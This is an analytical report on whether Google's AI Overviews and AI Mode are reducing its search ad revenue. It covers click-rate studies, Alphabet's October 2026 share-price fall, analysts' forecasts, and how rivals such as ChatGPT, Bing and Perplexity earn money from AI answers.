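Advertisers can see how often people click on their own ads. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) combines data from 53 brands, whose ads were shown 297 million times. Seer is a search marketing agency, so it benefits when clients worry about AI, but it publishes its method and says it can't prove causation. The table shows clicks as a percentage of the times a link or ad appeared.

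| | January 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid links, with Overview | 3.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Unpaid links, without | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Ads, with Overview | 14.6% | 15.1% | 16.2% |
| Ads, without | 26.0% | 21.0% | 21.9% |

In Seer's data for February 2026, people clicked on ads about a quarter less often when the query had an Overview. This difference can't be taken as the effect of AI, because Seer sorted queries by whether they had an Overview at its latest check and applied that sorting to every earlier month. Ads on the "with Overview" queries already had a much lower click rate than the others in January 2025, when some of those queries may not have had an Overview.

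The changes over time are more informative. If Overviews spread to more of these queries during 2025, click rates should have fallen. The rate for unpaid links fell by more than half before partly recovering, while the rate for ads rose slightly. This fits the experiment, in which Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid links but not noticeably on ads. However, Seer's rates count only ads that Google showed. If an Overview left room for two ads instead of four, Google could lose clicks even if each remaining ad was clicked as often as before.

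Search consultant Solis suggests in *Search Isn't Just Turning to AI, it's being Re-Monetized* that ads themselves may be taking clicks from unpaid links. She used Similarweb estimates for about 16,000 US queries on headphones, jeans, online games and greeting cards. In the year to January 2026, the click share of text ads rose by between 7 and 13 points, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Text Ad Click Share Rises Sharply In Some Verticals*. Whether Google benefited depends on how she calculated the shares. If they are shares of all searches, people clicked on more ads per search. If they are shares of clicks, the figure can rise without any benefit to Google. For example, if unpaid clicks fall from 80 to 50 while ad clicks stay at 20, the ad share rises from 20% to 29%.

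AI Mode showed far fewer ads than it could have. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries* reports that SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software, found text ads on 29.45% of the US commercial queries it checked where such ads were possible. Text ads appeared more often where clicks were expensive. The count leaves out product carousels, so the share with any kind of ad was probably higher. Even so, the finding supports the view that AI Mode earned less partly because Google had not yet filled it with ads.

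Evidence on prices is much weaker. A column on Search Engine Land reports that spending on Google search ads grew 9% in the first quarter of 2025 while clicks grew 4%, which implies that each click cost about 5% more. The column attributes this partly to AI Overviews, arguing that advertisers were competing for fewer clicks. That could happen, and it would protect Google's income at the advertisers' expense. But prices also rise when more businesses advertise or when each customer is worth more to them. Separating these causes would require comparing the price of the same ad slot with and without an Overview, and none of these datasets includes that comparison.

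### What the studies imply for revenue per search

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 42% of searches had an Overview, but those searches produced only about 22% of the ad clicks. Their best estimate is that Overviews did not change the number of ad clicks per search. If ad prices did not change either, Google earned as much from these searches as it would have without AI. That would support its claim that Overviews earn money at about the same rate as ordinary results.

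The experiment does not rule out a loss of ad clicks large enough to matter to Alphabet. If Overviews added or removed 0.005 ad clicks for each search on which they appeared, the change would hardly show in figures rounded to two decimal places. A loss of that size would be about 5% of all Google's ad clicks, which is large for a company whose paid clicks grew 8% in the latest quarter.

Outsiders don't know how many searches AI Mode handles. SparkToro found that only 0.34% of US searches reached it in early 2026. Google said in May that AI Mode queries were more than doubling every quarter, and two doublings would bring the share to about 1.4% by the third quarter. Even if all of those searches had replaced ordinary searches of average value and earned nothing, search revenue would have been only about 1.4% lower. That is too little for AI Mode to explain most of a five-point slowdown in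 growth.

SparkToro's figure is probably too low, however, because it leaves out Google's mobile app. Google's own numbers imply a much larger share. The 75 million people who used AI Mode each day in the third quarter of 2025 must have made at least 2.25 billion searches a month. If Google handled 5 trillion searches a year, that was already about 0.54% of its total. Four doublings would bring the share to almost 9% a year later. At that size, AI Mode could explain the whole slowdown if it mostly replaced searches that used to carry ads.

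None of these studies tests Schindler's claim that most AI Mode searches are incremental. SparkToro's finding that more searches now lead to another search fits his claim, but people may be searching again because the first answer did not help them.

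## How investors and analysts read the results

Investors have to decide what to pay for Alphabet's shares while knowing no more than outside researchers about what an AI search earns or costs. On 29 October 2026, the day after the quarterly report, the Class A shares fell 12.6%, from $324.89 to $283.82. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), an Associated Press report, called it the shares' worst day since they began trading.

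Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day, Miller reported for Fox Business in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (2026). Other news organisations estimated the loss at $479 billion or more, according to Mones in *Google Parent Alphabet Loses About $500 Billion in a Day* (2026). The share price fell by $41.07, so the estimates imply between 11.7 and 12.2 billion shares, and the difference between them probably comes mainly from the share count used. According to NBC News figures cited by Mones, only Nvidia has lost more in one day, with a fall of $589 billion in January 2025.

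Dollar records are easier to break now that companies are so large. On 18 earlier trading days in 2026, a US-listed company lost $200 billion or more. In percentage terms, Alphabet's fall was only slightly worse than its previous record, 11.6% in March 2020.

### What a fall in the share price measures

A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect it to make. If they expect profit to rise by 20% and it rises by 10%, the shares will probably fall, even if the profit is a record. The fall in Alphabet's share price therefore shows that expectations dropped, not that the company was losing money. Investors still valued it at well over $3 trillion that evening.

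Small changes in expectations can have large effects. A common simplified formula is:

value = next year's cash for shareholders ÷ (required return − long-term growth rate)

Suppose investors require a return of 9% a year and expect cash to grow 5% a year. Each $1 billion of next year's cash is then worth $25 billion (1 ÷ 0.04). If they lower their growth forecast to 4.5%, it is worth $22.2 billion, or 11% less. The result is the same if they still expect 5% growth but require a return of 9.5% because the company looks riskier. So pessimism about either search or borrowing could explain almost the whole fall on its own.

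### Which results fell short of forecasts

Most of the revenue forecasts below come from 张's *看了财报后，高盛、摩根大通双双下调谷歌目标价*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, and from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Alphabet's Rare Double Miss*. The operating income forecast follows from 金融界's *大行评级｜花旗：降Alphabet目标价至375美元，整体不确定性上升* (2026), a summary of a Citi report.

| | Forecast | Result | Difference |
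|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $127.9 billion | $127.6 billion | −0.3% |
| Search revenue | $64.9 billion | $63.4 billion | −2.4% |
| Google Cloud revenue | $29.1 billion | $30.7 billion | +5.7% |
| Operating income | $43.2 billion | $40.6 billion | −6% |
| Earnings per share | $3.01 | $2.12 | −30% |
| Earnings per share, adjusted | $3.00 | $2.67 | −11% |
| Free cash flow | −$2.7 billion | −$9.1 billion | $6.4 billion lower |

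TechSpot compared earnings of $2.12 a share with a forecast of about $3.01, which makes the shortfall look worse than it was. After 21% tax, the loss on Alphabet's shareholdings was about 55 cents a share, or roughly 60% of the shortfall. This matches the difference between $2.12 and Kiplinger's figure of $2.67. The $1.0 billion European fine accounts for another 8 cents, if analysts had not allowed for it. Even so, Kiplinger notes that it was the first time since the end of 2022 that both revenue and earnings had missed forecasts.

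Analysts had already expected search growth to slow from 17% to about 15%, the rate implied by their forecast of $64.9 billion. Growth was 12%, so only three points of the five-point drop were a surprise.

Search revenue fell short of its forecast by about $1.5 billion, and Cloud revenue beat its forecast by about $1.7 billion. These surprises would have roughly cancelled out if investors valued all revenue equally, so investors apparently care more about search. That is reasonable, because Google Services has a higher profit margin than Cloud and probably needs less new equipment to grow.

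But the missing search revenue, about $6 billion a year, is too small to explain the fall by itself. After the fall, the shares traded at roughly 19 times the profit that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2027. At that multiple, the missing revenue would be worth about $93 billion after tax even if all of it were profit, less than a fifth of the market value Alphabet lost. Investors who sold because of search must have expected the shortfall to grow.

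The same is true of the cash flow. The $6.4 billion surprise is little more than 1% of the lost value, and a fine and unsold inventory help explain the surprise. It matters mainly if it means Alphabet will need much more outside money in later years.

### Search or spending?

Alphabet published nearly all the bad news together, so the timing of the fall in its shares is weak evidence of the cause. The shares began to drop soon after the results came out, according to *Здобутки штучного інтелекту Google справили песимістичне враження на експертів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article. The mood then worsened towards the end of the earnings call, when Schindler mentioned AI Mode's lower monetisation. The shares were down more than 10% that evening, according to *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall* (Love and Alba, 2026). Schindler's remark can't have caused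 the whole fall, because the shares were already dropping, but the results had already shown the weak search revenue.

Other companies' shares are more informative, and they suggest that investors had not turned against AI spending in general. Four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose on 29 October, and Fortune reported that the index, which slipped 0.3%, would have risen without Alphabet. Microsoft ended the day roughly flat, and KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, rose 5.5% after good results of its own. Both should have been vulnerable if investors had soured on AI spending as a whole.

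Some of the worry spread. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.4%, and The National's *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s record plunge revives AI fears* (2026) described renewed doubts about AI shares. But Ross Mayfield of the investment firm Baird, whom Mones cites, noted that smaller companies did better than the market, which suggested that investors did not see trouble everywhere. The yield on ten-year US government bonds went down that day, from 5.05% to 4.94%, so a rise in interest rates cannot explain the fall in share prices.

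This suggests that investors were reacting mainly to news about Alphabet. It doesn't separate search from spending, since Alphabet's negative cash flow was also news about Alphabet. The smaller fall after the July results helps here, because search was doing well at the time:

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in search revenue | 17% | 12% |
| Total revenue compared with forecasts | +2.2% | −0.3% |
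| Free cash flow | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Forecast of 2026 capital expenditure | Raised by $15 billion | Unchanged |
| Change in share price | −6.9% | −12.6% |

Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, linked the July fall in Alphabet's shares to the negative cash flow and the higher spending forecast. FN2's *Earnings Intelligence* puts the fall at 5.7% after adjusting for the overall market's movement. By contrast, Microsoft left its spending plans unchanged the same month, and its shares rose about 9% in after-hours trading, according to Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*.

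So Alphabet's shares had already fallen because of its spending, even when search grew by 17%. In October they fell nearly twice as much, although Alphabet did not raise its 2026 spending forecast. Weak search revenue is the most obvious difference, and it probably explains much of the October fall.

It would be wrong to attribute the difference between the two falls to search, because Alphabet also said in October that spending would rise significantly in 2027, and its cash flow missed forecasts by a wide margin. Worries about spending and search also reinforce each other. Investors may accept heavy spending while search brings in more and more cash to pay for it, or slower search growth if the company doesn't need to borrow. If they would tolerate either problem without the other, there is no correct way to divide the blame between them.

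### How analysts explained the fall

Ygal Arounian of the investment firm Wedbush thought the slowdown in search outweighed everything else in the results, according to Kiplinger. Mike O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, said Google "showed vulnerability to AI". Analysts could blame search for the fall without believing it was in permanent decline. Arounian, for example, still recommended the shares and expected Google to be a winner as AI advertising develops.

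Two academics described the longer-term danger in Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026). Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University said that Google was once close to a monopoly but now has rivals with competitive products. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington said that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" because a rival would do so otherwise. He called this a transition period, but argued that people who rely on AI Overviews don't click on ads. The experiment by Agarwal and Sen found no such effect for AI Overviews, though it could have missed a small one. Shah's argument is more plausible for AI Mode.

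Сизов reports that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management said the problem stayed hidden for so long because conversations with AI lead people to make more queries. The growth of search in 2025 had reassured investors, but more queries can't support revenue indefinitely if each one earns less.

According to 张, Alphabet's managers attributed the slowdown mainly to currency movements, but also to the comparison with a strong quarter a year earlier. Analysts at Goldman Sachs added two reasons unrelated to AI. The European Union had ended a tax exemption for low-value imports, which affected some Asia-Pacific retailers, and media companies' advertising had returned to normal after the World Cup. Unlike currency movements, both could reduce paid clicks. Neither source estimates the size of these two effects, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown could be due to AI Mode.

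The case against Alphabet's spending depends more on future costs than on the latest quarter. 张 lists Goldman's forecasts:

| $ billion | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 203 | 350 |
| Free cash flow | −12.6 | −40.6 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 38.8 | 75.0 |

(Amortisation is the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents.) If Goldman is right, this charge will rise by $36 billion in 2027, which is over a fifth of Alphabet's operating income at the latest quarterly rate. The slowdown in search reduces revenue by about $11 billion a year. On these numbers, spending is the greater threat to profit in 2027. But much of the new equipment is for cloud customers who will pay to use it, while nothing comparable offsets lost ad revenue.

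If AI features in search accounted for 10% of the forecast $75 billion, they would cost $7.5 billion a year, or about 3% of current search revenue. The same share of depreciation was 1.3% of search revenue in the third quarter. Search would still be very profitable, but Google would have less room to run AI searches that earn little.

Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College who studies AI, told Marketplace that the fall was an overreaction. He expects the weakness in revenue to be temporary because Google has usually found ways to make money from new technology. He also noted that search brought in $63 billion during the quarter, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have no such income to draw on if they overspend on data centres.

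Google's record is a fair reason for optimism, since it overcame a similar problem when people began to search on phones. The $63 billion of income makes Alphabet safer than OpenAI or Anthropic, but investors knew about it before 29 October, so it isn't evidence that the fall was too large. In the simplified formula, a fall of 12.6% is justified if long-term growth will be a little over half a percentage point lower. One weak quarter is thin evidence of such a slowdown if AI Mode mostly adds searches, but growth could easily slow by more than that if AI Mode mostly replaces searches that used to carry ads.

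### Microsoft's cash flow in the same quarter

Microsoft published its results on the same day as Alphabet. The income figures below come from Microsoft's release, *FY27 Q1*, and the cash figures come from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

| July–September 2026, $ billion | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 127.6 | 92.3 |
| Operating income | 40.6 | 45.9 |
| Cash from operations | 42.3 | 58.0 |
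| Capital expenditure | 51.4 | 39.4 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | 18.6 |

Microsoft's capital expenditure, calculated here as cash from operations minus free cash flow, was 43% of revenue, slightly more than Alphabet's 40%. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative, unlike Microsoft's, because its operations brought in 33 cents of cash per dollar of revenue, compared with 63 cents at Microsoft.

Part of that gap should be temporary, because Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about $8 billion without the rise in working capital. Microsoft would still have been ahead, partly because it keeps half of its revenue as operating income. Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, while Alphabet raised $12.4 billion by selling new common shares.

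Microsoft's results show that a company can invest heavily in AI and still have cash left over. They are weak evidence about AI search, because Microsoft earns most of its money from businesses that pay for software and computing. Its search and advertising revenue, excluding traffic acquisition costs, grew 12%, the same rate as Google's search revenue, although the two companies measure it differently.

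### Forecasts since the fall

Analysts soon lowered their price targets, the prices they expect the shares to reach, usually within a year. The CNBC Investing Club, which runs its own portfolio, also lowered its price target, according to *CNBC Investing Club Cuts Alphabet Rating While Holding Its Position* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| | Old target | New target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $435 | $385 | −11.5% |
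| JPMorgan | $425 | $375 | −11.8% |
| Citi | $447 | $375 | −16.1% |
| CNBC Investing Club | $400 | $350 | −12.5% |

The lowest new price target was 23% above the closing price on 29 October. Goldman and Citi still recommended buying the shares. The CNBC Investing Club lowered its rating but kept its holding because of Google Cloud, and said it might buy again at 17 to 18 times earnings.

These targets are weak evidence that the market was wrong. Goldman's old target was 34% above the share price before the fall, and its new one is 36% above the price after it. An analyst who simply lowered the target in proportion to the share price would have reached almost the same number. Banks also have a reason to stay on good terms with Alphabet, because they earn fees when companies issue shares and bonds, and Alphabet has raised about $147 billion in nine months.

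The profit forecasts changed much less. Goldman cut its forecast of earnings per share by about 3% for both 2027 and 2028, to $15.01 and $18.53. It also cut the multiple of operating profit used in half of its valuation by nearly 8%, from 26 to 24. Most of the change in its target therefore seems to come from valuing each dollar of profit less highly, rather than from the lower profit forecasts.

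Citi published its new target on 2 November. The bank expects investors to focus on how much AI Overviews and AI Mode earn, sales of TPU systems, and capital expenditure and free cash flow in 2027, according to 金融界. Citi remained positive partly because it expects more investment in "RSI" to speed up the development of Google's models. RSI presumably means recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

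By December some commentators were more worried about costs than about search. *Alphabet kämpft mit den Kosten des eigenen Erfolgs* ("Alphabet struggles with the costs of its own success", 2026), a German commentary published on 1 December, argued that AI need not threaten the company's business model, since its cloud business and search engine were both growing.

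## Rival AI search services, and the cost of holding back

If Google had left AI answers out of search, some people would have kept using it and others would have asked ChatGPT instead. AI Mode's low earnings are therefore a burden only if they cost Google more than it would have lost to rivals by not offering AI answers.

### The argument for replacing one's own product

Chirag Shah told Marketplace that Google has to cannibalise its own product "because if they don't, somebody else will". The reasoning applies to any firm with a profitable product and a less profitable replacement. If the firm withholds the replacement, customers may buy one from a competitor, and the firm then earns nothing from them.

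Business writers call this the innovator's dilemma, and Kahn applied the term to Google in 2023. Google built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but held it back for fear that false or biased answers would damage its reputation. Kahn thought advertising was perhaps as important a reason, since a conversation seemed to leave less room for ads than a page of links. Google did not announce a public chatbot, Bard, until February 2023, after ChatGPT's success and a 12% fall in Alphabet's shares.

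By 2026 Google had largely accepted Shah's reasoning. Nate Elliott, an analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026), said Google wins by convincing people they don't need to go elsewhere for AI answers.

The strength of the argument depends on how many of their searches users move to a rival. Suppose a user makes ten searches a month that earn Google 1 unit each, and two of them are questions that suit a chatbot. If Google answers those two with AI and earns 0.4 units on each, it gives up 1.2 units. If it holds back and the user takes only those two questions elsewhere, it loses 2 units, so holding back is better unless the chance of losing them is above 60%. But if the user starts asking a chatbot everything, Google loses all 10 units, and a chance of that above 12% is enough to justify the AI answers.

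### Showing AI answers only where they pay

Google could avoid much of the lost ad revenue by showing AI answers only for searches that carry few ads and keeping ordinary results for people who want to buy something. It already does this to some extent. Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews appeared far more often on informational searches than on transactional ones.

Google has not kept Overviews within those limits. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites data from the marketing software firm Semrush showing that informational searches made up 91% of the searches that triggered an Overview in January 2025, but 57% in October. AI Mode is harder to limit, because users choose it themselves and can use it for shopping as easily as for information.

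Google could also have moved more slowly, and Microsoft's experience suggests it would have lost little at first. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, when Google had nothing similar in search. Kahn reported figures from the web analytics firm StatCounter showing that by July Bing's market share was essentially unchanged at 2.8%, while Google's had risen slightly to 93.1%.

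That was a test against a weak rival in its first five months. Bing had never held more than 3% of the market, and people who wanted a chatbot could go straight to ChatGPT, which did not get its own web search until October 2024. A company that delays today faces a service with over a billion weekly users, many of whom already ask it about things to buy. Bain's *How Customers Are Using AI Search* reports that shopping rose from 7.8% to 9.8% of a sample of ChatGPT prompts between January and June 2025, while the number of prompts in the sample grew by nearly 70%. Bain advises companies on such changes, but the sample comes from the data firm Sensor Tower. If the trend has continued, Google can no longer assume that the questions it loses are ones that would not have carried ads.

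### How much searching happens in ChatGPT

On 2 November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer work on ChatGPT, said its volume of "search-like queries" was about a fifth of Google's. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, found this surprising because Google reports record search volumes.

Fry counted questions for which ChatGPT searches the web. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Verge, he left out tasks such as defining a term and did not say where his figure for Google came from. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, adds that ChatGPT often searches the web when the user has not asked it to. So OpenAI could raise its count by making ChatGPT check facts online more often, even if people asked the same questions.

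Older estimates are lower. Stox, in *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google’s Search Volume*, started from 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in July 2025 and 13.7 billion Google searches a day, a figure based on Google's announcement of January 2025. He then applied several definitions of a search, using a study of 1.5 million conversations by researchers from OpenAI and Harvard:

| What counts as a ChatGPT search | Share of prompts | Compared with Google's searches |
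|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 100% | 18% |
| Things people traditionally looked up on Google | 65% | 12% |
| Requests for information or advice | 52% | 9% |
| Facts, products, recipes and the like | 24% | 4% |

The 65% is Stox's own judgement. He included translation and help with coding, because people have long used Google for both. Ehsan also cites an estimate of 7.5% from seoClarity, another search marketing firm.

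Fry's claim would require rapid growth since then. A fifth of 13.7 billion searches a day is about 19 billion a week, slightly more than the 18 billion messages of every kind that ChatGPT handled each week in July 2025. That is possible if its 1.2 billion weekly users each make about 16 searches a week. But the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and nobody outside it can check the claim.

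Even if Fry is right, Google has not lost a fifth of its searches. If Google handles 100 searches for every 20 on ChatGPT, it has 83% of the combined total, but it may be handling more searches than before ChatGPT existed. Silverio concluded that AI has made the search market bigger while shrinking Google's share of it. Graphite's *Five Percent* puts Google at 88% of the search engine market, but that figure excludes chatbots, so it doesn't reflect this change.

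Some chatbot use goes to Google rather than its rivals. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that people were increasingly choosing Gemini, Google's own chatbot.

### Whether chatbot users search less

Half of US adults now use AI chatbots and a quarter use them daily, according to a Pew survey from June 2026 that Silverio cites. Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, reports Similarweb's finding that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. That figure includes anyone who still uses Google but searches less often than before.

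In May 2025 Eddy Cue, a senior executive at Apple, said that searches in Apple's Safari browser had declined as people turned to AI. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7%. Cue was well placed to know, but evidence that Google faced strong competition would have helped both Apple and Google. Apple receives roughly $20 billion a year from Google, by one estimate, for making Google Search the default in Safari, and a US court was then considering whether to restrict such payments.

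Two studies tracked individuals before and after they started using a chatbot. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used desktop browsing records from 2022 and 2023 to compare 2,041 Americans who had begun using a chatbot at least weekly with people who started later. The new users searched as much as before for about 20 weeks. Then their searches fell, eventually by 21.7%.

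The decline was in questions, such as searches containing "how" or "why". Searches for the name of a website held steady, and so did the number of search ads people saw. Google offered AI answers in search only as an experiment in those years, so this is the closest evidence there is on what happens when it holds back. It lost searches but apparently few opportunities to show ads. But the chatbots of 2023 were much worse than today's, and most could not look up a current price.

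Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,008 US households between October 2024 and July 2025, while ChatGPT was adding web search. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose by about a quarter in the first four weeks of regular ChatGPT use. By weeks 20 to 30 they had fallen to 39% below their earlier level. Google was already showing AI Overviews by then. They did not prevent the decline, though it might have been larger without them.

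According to Shi and colleagues, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found a short-lived increase in searching and suggested that chatbots can complement search engines. The early rise may explain this more reassuring conclusion, since a study that follows people for only a few weeks could easily miss the later fall.

People choose when to take up ChatGPT, and may do so when they start a project that makes them search more. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change that users did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI gave web search to people who used ChatGPT without an account. They compared 945 households that used ChatGPT this way with 429 that used Gemini but not ChatGPT. Over the next 25 weeks, they found no overall change in conventional searches, with a margin of error of plus or minus nearly four a week. Households that had previously searched relatively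 little made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of 36%.

That drop needs some caution because the same households recorded only about one extra ChatGPT session every nine weeks, far too few to replace almost four searches a week. The drop would make sense only if web search made their existing ChatGPT sessions much more useful, or if they moved some questions to their phones, which the data don't cover.

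These results are compatible with the five-year high in query growth Pichai announced. ChatGPT reached at most 7.9% of active households in any month of the data. If all those households had cut their searches by 39%, total searches would have fallen by about 3%, which growth elsewhere could easily offset. If the quarter of US adults who now use chatbots daily have made the same cut, the loss is closer to 10% of US searches, assuming they used to search about as much as everyone else.

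The cost of losing searches to rivals depends on how much ad revenue those searches earn. If AI Mode explains the whole slowdown in search revenue, it costs Google about $11 billion a year, or 4.3% of that revenue. Losing 10% of searches would cost more than twice as much if they earned the average amount. If they were mostly questions that earned a third of the average, losing them would cost about 3.3% of search revenue, and Google would have done better to lose them than to offer AI Mode.

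Google also needs to know how many people stay because of its AI answers, but no published study measures this. The experiment that hid AI Overviews lasted two weeks, but Padilla and colleagues found that people took about 20 weeks to change their habits.

### How OpenAI pays for its answers

OpenAI started with subscriptions, charging $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus in 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). But in February 2026 the company began testing ads in the United States. The ads appear for people on the free version and on Go, a subscription tier, who make up the great majority of users, according to 杨's *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (2026). OpenAI labels the ads and says they do not influence the answers.

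OpenAI's income from ads has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ads had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion from tens of thousands of advertisers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, later gave a rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion is the safer figure, because an annualised rate scales recent sales up to a full year and Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days.

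Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year is 0.8% of Google's search revenue. If ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google, as Fry claims, it earns about 4% as much from advertising per search. With seoClarity's lower estimate of ChatGPT's search volume and the $3 billion rate, the figure is about 16%. Both figures overstate what ChatGPT earns per search, because some of its ads appear in conversations that are not searches.

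A competitor that set out to sell ads in conversations also earns far less per question than ordinary search does, which makes AI Mode's low earnings look less like a failure specific to Google. But the competitor's ads are less than a year old, so the comparison can't show how much a mature business of this kind would earn.

MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that days before OpenAI's announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results from the ads. The later growth suggests many companies still kept buying, perhaps from experimental budgets. Fry said ads had not hurt use of the product, and in October OpenAI announced that it would add pictures of sponsored goods.

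So far OpenAI has taken little advertising money from Google. Its ad revenue was running at about $1 billion a year in late August, during the quarter in which Google's search revenue fell short by an annualized $11 billion. Even if all of OpenAI's ad revenue would otherwise have gone to Google search ads, it would explain only about a tenth of the slowdown. For now, losing searches is a bigger threat to Google than losing advertisers.

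Ads also bring OpenAI little per person. $3 billion a year spread over 1.2 billion weekly users is $2.50 each, compared with $240 from a subscriber who pays $20 a month. Its other income comes from businesses that buy ChatGPT for their staff and from developers who pay by use.

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish accounts like Alphabet's, but Microsoft's results give some idea of its losses. Microsoft owned between a quarter and a third of OpenAI, and its share of the losses reduced its profit by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025. That implies OpenAI lost around $10 billion in that period. Much of the money will have gone on developing new models, so the figure does not measure what an answer costs. Losses of this size do show that OpenAI has depended on investors to pay for its growth, while Google can still draw on the profits of search.

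### Microsoft and Perplexity

Microsoft can afford AI answers because it sells software and computing to businesses. Bing is a small part of the company, and Microsoft had little search revenue to lose when it added a chatbot, Bing Chat. It has since renamed the chatbot Copilot, a name it also uses for AI in its office software.

Bing's share of search is now about 5%, according to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, whom Schwartz quotes. This may not be comparable with the 2.8% of 2023, because the two figures may count different countries and devices. Even if Bing has gained two points, most of the people who wanted AI answers went elsewhere. Microsoft may still benefit from them indirectly, because ChatGPT probably relies heavily on Bing for its web results, according to The Verge's article.

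Microsoft's experience is evidence that AI answers alone do not win users from Google. It is little help in estimating what those answers cost Google, because Microsoft, with 3% of the market, gains from nearly every question it attracts, while Google mostly answers people who already used it.

Perplexity, a start-up founded in 2022 to provide AI search, has no older product to protect. It sells subscriptions, and in November 2024 it began testing ads that appeared as sponsored follow-up questions. Less than a year later it stopped accepting new advertisers. Ads may fit badly with AI answers, but Perplexity also had a tiny audience compared with Google's, and advertisers prefer large ones. OpenAI's faster start with a similar product suggests that audience size was at least part of the problem.

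### Google's advantages, and its paid Gemini plans

Google could place ads in AI Mode from campaigns that businesses were already running, so it did not have to recruit new advertisers. Its own chips lower its computing costs. Google Services also has enough operating income to cover years of losses on AI searches while Google works out how to sell ads on them.

But Google also puts that income at risk. If ChatGPT earns a twentieth of what Google earns on a search, all of it is new revenue for OpenAI. When an AI answer replaces an ordinary Google search that carried ads, Google loses the difference between what the ads earned and what the AI answer earns. OpenAI can therefore accept an income per question that would be a disaster for Google across all its searches.

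Google can also charge users directly, and already sells paid Gemini plans with higher limits and more capable models. Alphabet does not report revenue from these plans separately from that of YouTube subscriptions, the Google Play app shop and devices. Google Services had revenue of about $25.5 billion in the third quarter from everything other than search and ads on partner sites. That figure includes YouTube's ads, so Gemini plans must account for much less.

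Google would need about 46 million more subscribers at $20 a month to make up $11 billion a year. That is plausible, since AI Mode has over a billion users, though subscribers probably ask more questions and cost more to serve. Google would need more than a billion subscribers to match all of its search revenue, so subscriptions can't replace ads. Giving away AI Mode also limits what Google can charge, because fewer people have a reason to pay as the free answers get better.
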